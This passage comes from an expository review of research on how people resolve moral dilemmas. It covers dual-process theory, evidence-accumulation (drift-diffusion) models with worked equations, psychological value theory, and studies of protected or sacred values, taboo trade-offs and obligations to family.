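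The true average may be even smaller. There were fewer small studies with results against the theory than expected, probably because researchers were less likely to publish them. One correction for this bias lowered the estimate to −0.02. Another lowered it to −0.11, a statistically significant effect opposite to the theory's prediction, but Rehren notes that this method tends to overcorrect.

Studies that combined several manipulations, such as a time limit with an instruction to answer intuitively, should have had the best chance of finding the effect, but their average was slightly below zero (g = −0.09). This counts against one defense that supporters of the theory could offer, which is that many of these manipulations are weak. A person under time pressure may still manage some reasoning, and one told to think carefully may not do it. Results also varied widely, even between measurements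 within the same study. Some of this variation may be because reflection moves different people in different directions, or because it matters only in some dilemmas.

People don't always need slow reasoning to take the greater good into account. Whether they do seems to depend partly on the numbers at stake. In the experiments reported in *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, accepting the sacrifice of one person could become effortless when it would save 500 people instead of five.

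### First answers and changes of mind

Bago and De Neys (2019) asked each participant to answer the same dilemma twice, because comparing rushed people with people who have time to think does not reveal whether anyone changed their mind. Participants first answered under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered again with as much time as they liked. Most of those who accepted the sacrifice in their final answer had also accepted it in their first, which is evidence against the idea that people usually accept it by overriding an initial refusal.

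Participants may have repeated their first answer to look consistent, so the method might underestimate how much reflection changes people's answers. The time limit and the dots may also have left room for a little reasoning, since people can quickly see that five is more than one. But the result counts against the view that people who accept the sacrifice typically have to reason their way past an initial refusal. A few participants did switch from refusing to accepting, so reasoning may sometimes override a first refusal.

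*Dual processes and moral conflict* presents evidence that even people who refuse are intuitively sensitive to the greater good. This would make sense if the reasons for accepting and for refusing both occurred to people early on. The evidence also fits Greene's later concession to De Neys about fast and slow processes.

Mouse-tracking can detect changes of mind before people answer. In two experiments, psychology students read a dilemma, clicked a box at the bottom of the screen, and moved the mouse to one of two answers in the upper corners. A path that bends towards the other answer suggests the student was partly drawn to it, and one that crosses the middle of the screen shows a reversal. On the override account, students who accepted a personal sacrifice should have first moved the mouse towards refusing it and then turned back.

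In the first experiment, the 91 students did not reverse more often when they accepted a personal sacrifice than when they refused one. They did reverse more often in dilemmas they later rated as difficult, so the method could detect conflict. In the second experiment, with 96 students, each answer box named an action and its result. These students reversed more often on their way to refusing than on their way to accepting, the opposite of what an override predicts. A few dilemmas that nearly everyone accepted accounted for most of that difference, so it probably doesn't show that the override usually works in the opposite direction.

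Students in both experiments read the story before they began to move the mouse, so some may have felt a strong reaction and overcome it while reading. The first experiment reduced this problem by hiding the proposed action until the student clicked, although students could sometimes have guessed it. Mouse-tracking therefore can't rule out an early override, but it provides no evidence for one.

Tinghög and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Gürçay and Baron, in which both answers are available intuitively and compete from the start. The person's choice depends on how strongly the dilemma favors each answer and how inclined they are towards each. Someone who cares a lot about how many people survive might accept the footbridge sacrifice immediately, while someone else hesitates and finally refuses. This model allows for two kinds of process, but neither has to finish before the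 other starts.

### What reflection changes

Manipulating time or attention changes how much people can think, but not what they think about. Two people can each spend a minute on the footbridge dilemma, one working out how many would live and the other asking whether the man has a right not to be pushed. If reflection takes both forms, studies that vary only the amount of thinking may find no average effect.

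In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked some participants to think about reasons that would justify their answers and others to trust their gut reactions. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, four versions each of 12 stories. The versions varied whether acting would do more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required the action. The researchers analyzed the answers with the CNI model, which separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general preference for inaction.

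In all three experiments, participants who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms than those who answered intuitively. On a scale from 0 to 1, their sensitivity was 0.49 compared with 0.40 in the first experiment, 0.62 compared with 0.56 in the second, and 0.67 compared with 0.61 in the third. Sensitivity to consequences rose only in the second experiment, from 0.29 to 0.32. If reflection mainly helped people to count lives, it should have increased sensitivity to consequences more consistently than sensitivity to norms.

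The effect did not come from thinking for longer. After the researchers excluded unusually slow participants from the first experiment, the two groups spent about the same time on the task, and the effect on norms remained. In the third experiment, another group took a moment to think about their intuitions. Their sensitivity to norms was 0.59, no higher than that of people who went with their gut.

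This result would not have shown up under the usual way of scoring dilemmas, which uses only cases like the footbridge, where a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm. Ng and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in any experiment when they looked only at those cases.

Quinlan and Cohen object that the CNI model doesn't account for mistakes, so a person who cares about a norm but misapplies it looks insensitive to it. Thinking about reasons might therefore only have made participants more careful. But greater care should also have raised sensitivity to consequences, and that sensitivity didn't rise in two of the three experiments. A social explanation is harder to rule out. Participants in the reasons group knew that they would have to explain themselves, and people reject the sacrifice more often when they think that others are watching. Refusing to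 kill may be easier to defend in public than killing one person to save five.

The experiments are evidence against the view that every refusal is an emotional reaction the person failed to overcome. *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that people can check an option against a moral standard without having, or even anticipating, an emotional reaction. Thomson made a similar check when she compared the switch and footbridge cases to see whether her judgments were consistent. If she had found no relevant difference, she would have had a reason to revise one judgment, but not necessarily the one about the footbridge.

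Studies of individual differences support the same conclusion. Ng and colleagues cite research in which more reflective people were more inclined both to maximize good outcomes and to avoid doing harm. Standard dilemmas force people to choose between the two, which may be why Patil et al. (2021) found the evidence linking reasoning to accepting harm for a better outcome inconsistent. Researchers also disagree about what a working memory experiment by Moore and colleagues showed. Greene counted it as support for his view, but Tinghög and colleagues say it found no general effect of working memory on moral judgment.

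Reasoning can also supply justifications for an answer that a person has already reached. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that this is its usual role in moral judgment. Part of his evidence was that people often stand by a judgment they can't give a reason for, which researchers call moral dumbfounding. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, a study with 1,686 participants, found that people offered fewer reasons for their judgments while doing another task. So finding reasons takes effort, even when making the judgment does not.

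Haidt's account is incomplete, because thinking about reasons changed people's answers in Ng and colleagues' experiments. The timing may matter. Ng and colleagues' participants thought about reasons before answering, whereas Stanley and colleagues had people choose first and then evaluate reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. Stanley and colleagues' participants rarely changed their decision, even when the reasons opposed it. They may have become attached to their choice, or they may have already considered the same reasons and found them too weak.

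## How competing values are weighed until one option wins

If people think of reasons both for accepting and for refusing a sacrifice early on, something has to settle the competition between them. Dual-process theory is vague about what does. Quinlan and Cohen point out that if the choice depended only on whether an emotional process or a reasoned one finished first, the faster process would nearly always win, and the slower could never interfere with it. The slower process could interfere only if people waited for both to finish. But then refusals would also be slow, because people would have to wait for the reasoning before refusing.

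Evidence accumulation is a more definite proposal, in which support for each option builds up over time, with random fluctuations, and the person chooses as soon as one option has enough. Because it describes the whole course of the decision, it predicts how long people take as well as what they choose.

### Support that builds up to a boundary

The best-known version is the drift-diffusion model. Suppose someone has to decide whether to throw the switch, and let x be the balance of support between acting and refusing. It starts at a point z, somewhere between 0 and a. If x reaches a, she acts, and if it reaches 0, she refuses. Until then it changes from moment to moment:

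dx = v dt + s dW

The term dt is a very short time. The drift rate v is the average speed and direction in which support moves, so a positive v means her reasons favour acting on the whole. The last term is a random change, up or down, whose typical size depends on s. It might reflect her attention shifting between the five workmen and the one.

How often she acts follows from a convenient fact. As x moves about, the average of exp(−2vx/s²) stays the same, because the effects of the drift and the noise on it cancel out. Its average at the end must therefore equal its value at the start. At the end, x is at a with probability P and at 0 with probability 1 − P, so

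exp(−2vz/s²) = P exp(−2va/s²) + (1 − P)

Solving for P gives the probability that she acts from any starting point:

P(upper) = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²))

If she starts midway between the boundaries, this simplifies to

P(upper) = 1 / (1 + exp(−va/s²))

The average time is just as easy to find. Since x moves by v per unit of time on average, the average distance from start to finish, aP − z, must equal v times the average decision time. For a start midway, that gives

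mean decision time = (a/2v) tanh(va/2s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. Measured response times are longer, because people also need time to take in the question and press a key.

The figures below illustrate the effect of each quantity and don't come from an experiment. The noise s is 1 throughout, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Drift v | Boundary a | Start z | Chance of acting | Mean time |
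|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 (midway) | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 (midway) | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 52% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 (midway) | 88% | 3.05 |

With a drift of 0.5, her reasons favour acting, but she would still refuse about a quarter of the time if she faced the same dilemma afresh. The same process produces both her refusals and her decisions to act. With a drift of 0.1, her reasons are almost balanced, so her choice is close to a coin toss and takes slightly longer. A drift of 2 would make her act 98% of the time and roughly halve the time she needs.

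Doubling the distance between the boundaries makes her more cautious, because she needs more support for an option before she chooses it. Noise is less likely to make her pick the option with weaker reasons, but she takes more than three times as long to decide.

Moving the starting point from 1 to 0.6 biases her towards refusing. Her reasons are as strong as before, but her chance of acting falls from 73% to 52%.

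A researcher could not detect that bias from her choices alone, because someone who started midway with a drift of 0.04 would also act 52% of the time. But their response times would differ. The person who started midway would take 1.00 on average for either answer, while the one with the starting bias would take 0.62 to refuse and 1.13 to act, because she started closer to refusing. A starting bias alone could therefore produce slow acceptances, which were once the main evidence for an override by a second process.

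Changing how cautious people are also separates the two cases. Suppose both people double the distance between their boundaries, so that each needs more support before deciding, and the biased one still starts 0.4 below the midpoint. Her chance of acting rises to 81%, because her reasons have more time to overcome her starting bias. The other person's rises only to 54%, because she has little reason to act. So if people refuse mainly because of a starting bias, even though their reasons favour the sacrifice, getting them to decide on less support should noticeably increase refusals. Rehren's review shows no sign of this, since the average effect of time pressure and mental load was close to zero, but the studies did not measure how much support people required.

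The simple model also keeps the drift fixed throughout the decision. If the leading option changed how people judged the reasons, the drift would grow as they got closer to a boundary.

### Psychological value theory

The equations don't specify where the drift comes from. Cohen and Ahn (2016) gave one answer in psychological value theory, which holds that people resolve moral dilemmas the way they choose between foods or purchases, by trying to pick the option they value more. Psychological value is how important, worthwhile or useful something seems to a person. Like other perceptions, it varies from moment to moment, so the theory represents it as a spread of values instead of a single number.

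How quickly and consistently someone chooses depends on how far the two spreads overlap. If someone almost always values an orphan above an assassin, the spreads hardly overlap, so support builds steadily for the orphan and the choice is quick and consistent. If the spreads overlap almost completely, as they might for a judge and an astronaut, support shifts back and forth between them and the choice is slow and unpredictable.

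The theory explains only part of why the hospital director finds it hard to choose which of the two dying boys should get the one liver. The options have about equal value, so it predicts a slow decision that could go either way. But it would predict the same for a choice between two equally good toasters, which people don't feel torn about. To account for the difference, the theory would have to add that people demand more support before deciding when lives are at stake. That would explain why they take longer, but not why they would still be troubled afterwards.

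The theory's main strength is that researchers can measure the values separately from the choices. In *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023) used American students' values to predict the answers of students in Britain and China. In earlier work, Cohen and other colleagues had asked the American students to value people and objects against a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points, so something they thought was worth half as much would get 500.

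Each participant answered 120 versions of one bare scenario. One person was about to be killed, and the participant could save that person only by causing the death of another, who was otherwise safe. The two people came from a list of 23 social roles, including nun, thief, soldier and homeless adult. Participants first read the scenario with the roles hidden, so that response times would exclude most of the reading time. In the second and third experiments, the options were groups of different sizes, such as 3 nuns and 47 soldiers.

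The researchers compared a model that started midway between the boundaries with one that allowed a starting bias. The table shows what share of the variation in average choices and response times each model accounted for.

| Participants analysed | Midway start | With starting bias | Estimated bias towards doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 in Britain, single people | 84% | 88% | 10% |
| 58 in Britain, groups | 91% | 91% | 4% |
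| 39 in China, groups | 32% | 93% | 57% |

The bias is how far the starting point is from the midpoint, as a percentage of the distance from the midpoint to the boundary. In the simple model above, with a drift of 0.5, a bias of 10% would lower the chance of acting from 73% to 69%, and a bias of 57% would lower it to 40%.

Participants' choices depended on more than the number of lives. In the second British experiment, the difference in group size explained 34% of the variation in how often people saved the larger group, whereas a slightly more complex model based on value explained 87%. The results in China were almost the same. Cohen and colleagues conclude that group size matters only because it changes value. That is a reasonable reading, but numbers still matter, since the American students had valued whole groups and could take into account how many people were in each.

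### How much the theory explains

Quinlan and Cohen write that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variance across cultures and scenarios. Cohen helped create the theory and is an author of every study they cite for it, so researchers with no stake in the theory would need to reproduce the result before anyone could treat the figure as established.

The figure is also limited because Cohen and colleagues measured how well the model matched the average of all participants' answers at each level of overlap. A model can match averages almost perfectly and still predict poorly what one person will do in one dilemma. The researchers themselves say that the theory can't predict individual responses. They also removed six British participants who performed no better than chance, reasoning that these people weren't paying attention. Perhaps they weren't, but someone who thinks that every life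 counts equally might give the same answers.

Even so, the fit is good evidence that people are quicker and more consistent when they value one person much more than the other. The values came from different people in another country, who gave them without seeing any dilemma, and the models had only four or five adjustable quantities. When the researchers fitted the models to part of the data and tested them on the rest, the models still explained between 82% and 89% of the variation.

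Most of the 93% for China depended on a bias that the researchers estimated from the Chinese answers. Without it, American values and a midway start explained only 32%. The researchers interpret the bias as a view about which mistake is worse: doing nothing when the person about to die is more valuable, or acting when the bystander is. Someone who thinks the second mistake is worse will demand more support before acting. The researchers suggest that Chinese participants see that mistake as worse than British participants do. But the British students took the test in a laboratory, while the Chinese students took it on their own computers and without practice trials, so culture was not the only difference between them.

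The theory explains the footbridge case in the same way. *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* (Cohen and Quinlan, 2025) reports three experiments in which a change in response bias accounted for people's different choices in variations of the trolley problem. On this view, a person values the five workmen just as much on the footbridge as at the switch, but she is more reluctant to push than to throw the switch because she is more worried about killing the wrong person.

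It seems odd to describe Thomson's objection to pushing the man in these terms, since she appealed to his rights and was not afraid of misjudging who was worth more. A bias parameter measures how strongly people lean towards doing nothing, but not why they do, which could be a dislike of pushing people, respect for rights, or fear of blame. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about their model of the British and Chinese answers, which includes the lean without attributing it to any particular ethical strategy. Their theory may therefore be right about the form of the decision and still be compatible with most of the emotional account.

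Response bias can also explain too many possible results. Quinlan and Cohen discuss an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues in which participants could divert an electric shock from five mice to one. Of those who faced real cages, 16% let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34% of those who read about the same situation. A change in response bias readily explains this difference, as Quinlan and Cohen say, but it would have explained the opposite result equally well. The explanation becomes testable only when the same bias also has to fit the response times, as it did in the cross-cultural experiments.

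### Is moral weighing like other kinds of weighing?

Psychological value theory treats moral judgment as an ordinary use of a general decision process. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, tested part of this idea by comparing moral choices with judgments of size. Fifty-three students in Zurich first rated 73 pictures of social situations, some violent, for how serious a moral violation each showed and how much of a grey frame each covered. The researchers had edited the pictures so that the two ratings were unrelated.

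The students then saw the pictures in pairs while in a brain scanner. In some blocks of trials they chose the picture with the more serious violation, and in others the one that covered more of the frame. They had three seconds to answer. Moral conflict was high when a student had rated the two violations almost equally serious (4 points apart on a 100-point scale) and low when the ratings were 28 points apart.

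The researchers fitted four drift-diffusion models to each student's answers. The same model was best for both tasks. In this model, the drift rate is proportional to the difference between the two pictures:

v = kE

where E is the difference in seriousness or in size, and k is how efficiently the person turns that difference into a decision. Models in which the boundaries moved closer together over time, so that people settled for less support the longer they took, did not do better. Students who were efficient in one task tended to be efficient in the other (r = 0.45), and those who were cautious in one tended to be cautious in the other (r = 0.54).

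The brain activity was much less similar. As moral conflict increased, activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the right posterior temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that researchers often link to thinking about other people's minds. A neighbouring part of the temporoparietal junction became less active as the pictures got closer in size. No area responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people make both kinds of choice by a similar procedure, but that the brain carries it out in different places.

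This only partly supports the argument by Cohen and colleagues that a general valuation system drives moral choices. They cite research on areas such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but Zhu and colleagues found no robust response there, perhaps because their task did not require participants to trade one kind of value for another. The equation is also flexible enough to fit judgments of both violence and size, so a good fit tells us rather little about what is distinctive in a moral decision.

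The task also wasn't a moral dilemma, because students only had to say which of two violations was worse, and nobody would be harmed whatever they answered. A person can find it hard to say whether a robbery is worse than an assault without having any reason to feel torn. The study can't test for a starting bias, because the researchers defined the boundaries as the correct and incorrect answers, judged by each student's own earlier ratings, and fixed the start midway between them.

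### Where feelings could enter

Accumulation models can represent feelings in several ways, though they are sometimes presented as an alternative to emotional accounts of moral choice. A person's dislike of pushing a man could lower the drift towards pushing, so that it counts as one reason among others. It could also move her starting point towards refusing before she has considered anything else. Strong feelings could bring the boundaries closer together, so that she decides on less support. A feeling that lowers the drift keeps its influence however long she thinks, while the effect of a starting bias fades as she becomes more cautious.

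Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation*, tested which of these happens when people judge single words. Thirty Chinese students saw 96 words, half moral, like "loyalty", and half immoral, like "betrayal", and had 1.6 seconds to classify each one. An earlier group had rated how moral and how emotionally positive the words were, so the researchers could compare words that were similar in one respect and different in the other.

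Emotion affected the students' judgments more than moral strength did. Among moral words of similar moral strength, students classified the most emotional in an average of 538 milliseconds and the least emotional in 634. In the model, strong positive emotion increased the drift rate for moral words. Strong negative emotion brought the boundaries closer together for immoral words, which the researchers interpret as less cautious judgment. How moral or immoral a word was did not reliably affect the drift rate or the boundaries.

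The evidence for the change in caution is weak. The researchers required 95% of the estimated differences to lie on one side of zero, and 96.1% did. They also left wrong answers out of the analysis of response times, although the number of wrong answers is one of the main clues to whether someone was cautious or had strong evidence. Each group contained only eight words.

Two other claims have even less support. Lin and colleagues predicted that people process emotion before moral content. If so, students should have recognised immoral words faster than moral ones when they only had to say whether a word was positive or negative, but they did not. The researchers also say that a model with a starting bias against immoral words fitted better than one without. But on their measure, where lower is better, the model with the bias scored −6521.1 and the one without scored −6522.1, a difference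 that if anything slightly favours the model without the bias.

Classifying "betrayal" as immoral takes about half a second and involves no competing reasons, so the study can't show how feelings affect choices in the footbridge dilemma. It is useful mainly for its method. A similar experiment with matched dilemmas, enough answers from each person and separate ratings of how each option feels could show whether harm aversion changes the drift rate, the starting point or the decision boundaries.

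### Compromises and consistent rankings

The two boundaries in these models stand for opposite answers, but many dilemmas also allow a compromise. Sartre's student could have stayed until his mother had someone else to live with, and then gone to England. Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, propose that the mind has a system for finding such compromises. When a person faces a dilemma, this system ranks all the solutions she can think of, including ones that are impossible in the circumstances, by how morally right they seem. The highest-ranked possible solution then strikes her as the right one. She forms a new ranking for each situation.

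To test this, the researchers used a dilemma about a war in which bombing civilians would end the fighting sooner and so save soldiers. Participants could spare as many civilians as possible, save as many soldiers as possible, or choose a balance between the two. The 21 scenarios varied the number of civilians who would have to die for each soldier saved. The researchers report that people did choose compromises, and that their judgments changed with this number.

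They also checked whether each person's answers could all come from one ranking, using a test from economics called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under this test, choosing one outcome when another was available shows that you rank the first at least as high as the second. Your choices fail if they imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that you rank one outcome at least as high as another and also rank it lower.

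An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person cares only about how many civilians and soldiers survive, and more survivors of either kind are always better. In the first scenario, 15 civilians and 30 soldiers are at risk, and each civilian who dies saves two soldiers. She sacrifices one civilian, so 14 civilians and 2 soldiers survive. She could have sacrificed seven, so that 8 civilians and 14 soldiers survived. She must therefore rank (14 civilians, 2 soldiers) at least as high as (8, 14), and so above (2, 14), which has six fewer civilians than (8, 14) and the same number of soldiers.

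In the second scenario, 30 civilians and 15 soldiers are at risk, and saving each soldier means sacrificing two civilians. She sacrifices 28 civilians, so 2 civilians and 14 soldiers survive. She could have saved 14 civilians and 8 soldiers instead, which is better than saving 14 civilians and 2 soldiers. She must therefore rank saving 2 civilians and 14 soldiers above saving 14 civilians and 2 soldiers. Her first choice implied the reverse, so no single ranking can produce both choices.

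Someone who answered the 21 scenarios at random would usually contradict themselves in this way, but Guzmán and colleagues found that people's judgments passed the test. This is hard to explain if emotion sometimes wins and calculation sometimes wins, with nothing to coordinate them. But passing shows only that a consistent ranking could have produced the answers, and a person who never sacrifices a civilian would pass too. It doesn't show that the ranking is a good one, or that the mind has a special system for constructing it.

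Greene objected in 2023 that dual-process theory can accommodate compromises. Guzmán and colleagues replied that no version of the theory explains why people's trade-offs are consistent, or why they change with context, such as whether the people at risk had been willing to take part. Greene's point about compromise is fair. Quinlan and Cohen note that he and Shenhav had already proposed that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines emotional responses with explicit reasoning into an "all things considered" judgment, and such a judgment can be a compromise. But Greene and Shenhav's proposal does not specify how much weight each side receives, so dual-process theory is compatible with consistent trade-offs but does not predict them.

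The trade-off account describes which solution a person will judge to be right, but not how long she will take or how often she will answer differently when asked again. Accumulation models predict both, so the two could be combined. The ranking would determine the drift, and people would choose slowly and inconsistently when the top options ranked close together.

Any such combination has to account for evidence that people's rankings depend on how researchers ask for them. *Moral preference reversals*, a series of experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, compared several methods, including choosing directly between two acts, rating each act, and matching, in which people typically give the number that would make two acts equally good. When participants answered by matching, they more often judged it better to kill one person directly and save many than to kill one indirectly and save a few.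 The number of lives seems to have counted for more when people had to supply a number. The reversals were related to how much participants trusted their intuitions.

This does not contradict the results on consistency. Guzmán and colleagues asked all their questions in one format. They propose that people construct their rankings as they go along, and someone who does this can rank outcomes consistently within one format but differently in another. The reversals are a greater problem for psychological value theory, which holds that people bring fairly stable values to every question. Cohen and Quinlan could try to attribute the reversals to response bias, as they do with the footbridge dilemma. But in a matching task people name a number instead of choosing between acting and doing nothing, so it isn't obvious which response they would be biased towards.

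## Values people refuse to trade

If support for the options builds up until one wins, a strong enough reason for an option can outweigh any reason against it. Many people deny this about some of the things they value. They say that no economic gain could justify felling an old-growth forest, or that nobody may put a price on a human life. Psychologists call such values protected, or sacred. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) describe a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and objects even to comparing with ordinary goods. They add that people's actual choices may not be consistent with this.

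Researchers usually identify protected values with a questionnaire. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read 13 situations to 50 students in Philadelphia. The students said whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or never acceptable. They gave the second answer 57% of the time. Other questionnaires ask how much people agree with statements about one value, such as "you can't quantify it with money" (quoted by Demaree-Cotton and Kahane).

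These answers don't show how much a person cares. In Baron and Leshner's study, 90% of the students said that nothing could justify a company dumping its trash in a local river, but only 64% said the same about doctors removing dying patients' organs without consent. The students can hardly have thought the dumping was worse, but it is probably harder to imagine a large benefit from dumping trash than from a supply of organs.

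The values people refuse to trade also depend on their political group. Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling votes, transplant organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians were barely annoyed.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

A taboo trade-off sets a protected value against money, convenience or some other ordinary good. A tragic trade-off sets two protected values, or two claims based on the same protected value, against each other. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, a hospital director faces a tragic trade-off when he must choose which of two dying boys gets the only available liver. In their taboo version, saving a five-year-old called Johnny would cost the hospital $1,000,000 that it could spend on equipment and salaries.

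Each of the 228 participants read one version, in which the director either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. Participants also read what he chose, then rated him and his decision. The researchers combined several ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

The slow director caused more outrage than the quick one in the taboo version (4.48 against 3.23), but less in the tragic version (3.18 against 4.37), whichever boy he saved. Hesitating over the money counted against the director even if he then saved Johnny, as most people wanted. Outrage averaged 3.43 when he saved Johnny after long thought, compared with 1.51 when he did so at once.

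Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that merely considering a taboo trade-off is a moral offence. A simpler explanation may be that observers are judging what the director values, using his speed as a clue. If people decide slowly when two options are close in value, a director who agonises over the million dollars seems to value the boy's life at about that much, and one who chooses instantly between two boys seems to think that one of them matters much less. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, or even show that speed was the clue, because the quick director always found the decision easy as well.

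People who make such choices themselves report a similar pattern. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite experiments by Hanselmann and Tanner, who asked students in Zurich to imagine, for example, running a village after a flood. Paying for flood protection meant giving up cosmetic improvements to the village square in the taboo version, and a training project for unemployed teenagers in the tragic version. A routine choice between two job offers involved no protected value. The students rated their feelings before they chose.

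| Average rating | Routine | Taboo | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, first experiment (1–7) | 2.89 | 2.34 | 5.25 |
| Negative emotion, first experiment (1–7) | 2.90 | 3.28 | 4.75 |
| Difficulty, second experiment (1–7) | 3.77 | 3.11 | 4.64 |
| Negative emotion, second experiment (1–5) | 1.86 | 2.07 | 2.74 |

Taboo trade-offs were the easiest of the three, although they felt slightly worse than routine ones in the first experiment. That difference in feeling was not significant in the second. So a choice can be unpleasant without being hard. The researchers suggest that a protected value makes a choice easier because it settles the matter on its own. But the students may have thought flood protection was far more important than a nicer square, in which case ordinary weighing would have been just as easy.

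### Whether people mean it

Someone who really gives infinite weight to avoiding a harm must also give infinite weight to avoiding any risk of it, because infinity multiplied by even a tiny probability is still infinity. She should refuse a one-in-ten-million chance of the harm as firmly as a one-in-ten chance.

Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 49 people to imagine they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included a fatal allergy in one eater in a million and the extinction of a wild plant. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The researchers counted a value as protected if the participant said the wheat would be acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then.

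When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, participants approved the wheat in 43% of the cases where they had expressed a protected value. Approval fell to about 10% when the chance of harm was one in 1,000, and to 7.5% when it was one in ten. Where they had expressed no protected value, the approval rates were 86%, 51% and 34%.

A large but finite weight would explain someone who changes her answer in this way. Let L be how bad the harm is to her and B how good the benefit is. If she weighs the harm by its probability p, she approves when

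pL < B

Someone who approves an action when the chance of harm is one in ten million, but refuses when it is one in 1,000, must think the harm is between 1,000 and 10 million times as bad as the benefit is good. They give the harm enormous weight, but would still accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for the benefit.

She might instead be treating one in ten million as zero, in which case her value could still be infinite. Baron and Leshner therefore ran another experiment that varied the number of harms as well as their probability. Participants were more willing to accept 1 instance of a harm than 125, even when they had said the value was protected. If each instance were infinitely bad, one should have been enough to make them refuse. The number did not clearly matter more for values that people did not protect, though only 29 participants had values of both kinds.

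In one experiment, the researchers also challenged people directly by asking them to think of benefits that would justify forbidden acts. The share of challenged items that participants protected fell from 48% to 34%, while the share of unchallenged items hardly moved. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems overstated, because participants kept 34 of the 51 protected values that were challenged, including about 16 for which they had just thought of a counterexample. And in 57% of the protected cases with the wheat, people didn't approve even the smallest risk in exchange for a certain benefit.

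### When two protected values collide

A person who gave two values infinite weight would be stuck whenever the two conflicted. Shortland and Alison (2019), in *Colliding sacred values*, argue that this can happen in war. They built their theory from the accounts of soldiers with combat experience, including in Iraq and Afghanistan. In their theory, when two values that a soldier regards as non-negotiable conflict, he finds each outcome intolerable and keeps going over the options without being able to choose, so he acts too late or not at all. When only one such value is at stake, he commits more readily to the least bad option.

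Baron and Leshner found much less paralysis. They asked people to imagine being the US president and choosing which of two programmes to cut, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. Participants gave one programme priority in 53% of cases when both involved protected values, compared with 57% when neither did. When both values were protected, participants said that either cut would be wrong in only 7% of cases, and that neither would be immoral in 66%. However, they were about twice as likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% against 12%). Perhaps people call a value absolute partly because they don't expect it to conflict with another.

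The two results are compatible. Cutting a budget on a web page is much easier than deciding who will be left without help under fire, and Baron and Leshner used a loose definition of protected values in this experiment. A soldier can also put off his decision, whereas participants were asked for an answer. In an accumulation model, soldiers may have almost no drift and demand a lot of support before acting, which would produce long delays even if none of their values were infinite.

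There is also reason to be cautious about the soldiers' accounts. Shortland and Alison present their theory as still needing tests, and people tend to remember the decisions that tormented them. Observers also think better of someone who struggles over a tragic choice, so soldiers have some reason to describe a struggle, perhaps without realising it.

### Obligations to family

Most sacrificial dilemmas involve strangers, so they leave out the kind of duty that troubled Sartre's student. He owed his mother something that nobody else owed her. Philosophers call such duties agent-relative, because they depend on who is deciding. *But he's my brother* (Lee and Holyoak, 2019) treats them as one kind of protected value.

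In the first experiment, 169 people imagined seeing signs of a possible crime. In one scenario, a man in a red cap argues with another man and disappears with him into an alley, where the other man is soon lying on the ground. The man in the cap may have attacked him or acted in self-defense. Some participants read that the man in the cap was a stranger, and others read that he was their brother.

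Participants were much less willing to report their brother to the police (2.57 against 4.41 on a six-point scale). They were also less convinced that he had committed a crime (2.83 against 4.19) and judged his behaviour less unethical. Lee and Holyoak see this as a coherence shift, in which people change how they judge the reasons so that the reasons favour the winning option. If the brother probably did nothing wrong, protecting him no longer conflicts with the law. But knowing someone well can also be a good reason to doubt that he would attack a stranger.

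A second experiment removed the doubt about what had happened, and people were still less willing to report a brother than a stranger. Family obligation seems to affect the choice directly, as well as changing what people believe. But people also appear to weigh loyalty against the seriousness of the crime. In the first experiment, they were more willing to report a felony, such as a stabbing, than a misdemeanour, and there was no sign that seriousness mattered less for brothers than for strangers.

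### Being a good person and looking like one

People may refuse some trades more because of how they see themselves than because of what is at stake. Tetlock and colleagues argue that certain comparisons are incompatible with certain relationships. For example, a man who works out how much money he would take to give up a friend shows that he isn't much of a friend. On this view, people avoid taboo trade-offs partly to preserve their sense of who they are.

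Tetlock and colleagues suggest that considering taboo deals makes people feel morally tainted and want to cleanse themselves. They found some support for this in a study of student political activists. They asked the students to volunteer for a campaign against the sale of adoption rights, either before or after the students had considered a list of taboo deals. Liberals and conservatives were keener to help if asked afterwards, by about a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that the list may also have made the threat of such deals seem more real.

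Reputation gives people a separate reason to refuse. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite studies in which participants distrusted people who were willing to trade one protected value against another, and considered them immoral. Someone who expects this reaction may refuse in public a trade she would accept in private, which would help explain why people reject sacrifices more often when they think others are watching. Reputation doesn't easily explain refusals that people would also make in private, but those refusals could still protect a person's image of herself.

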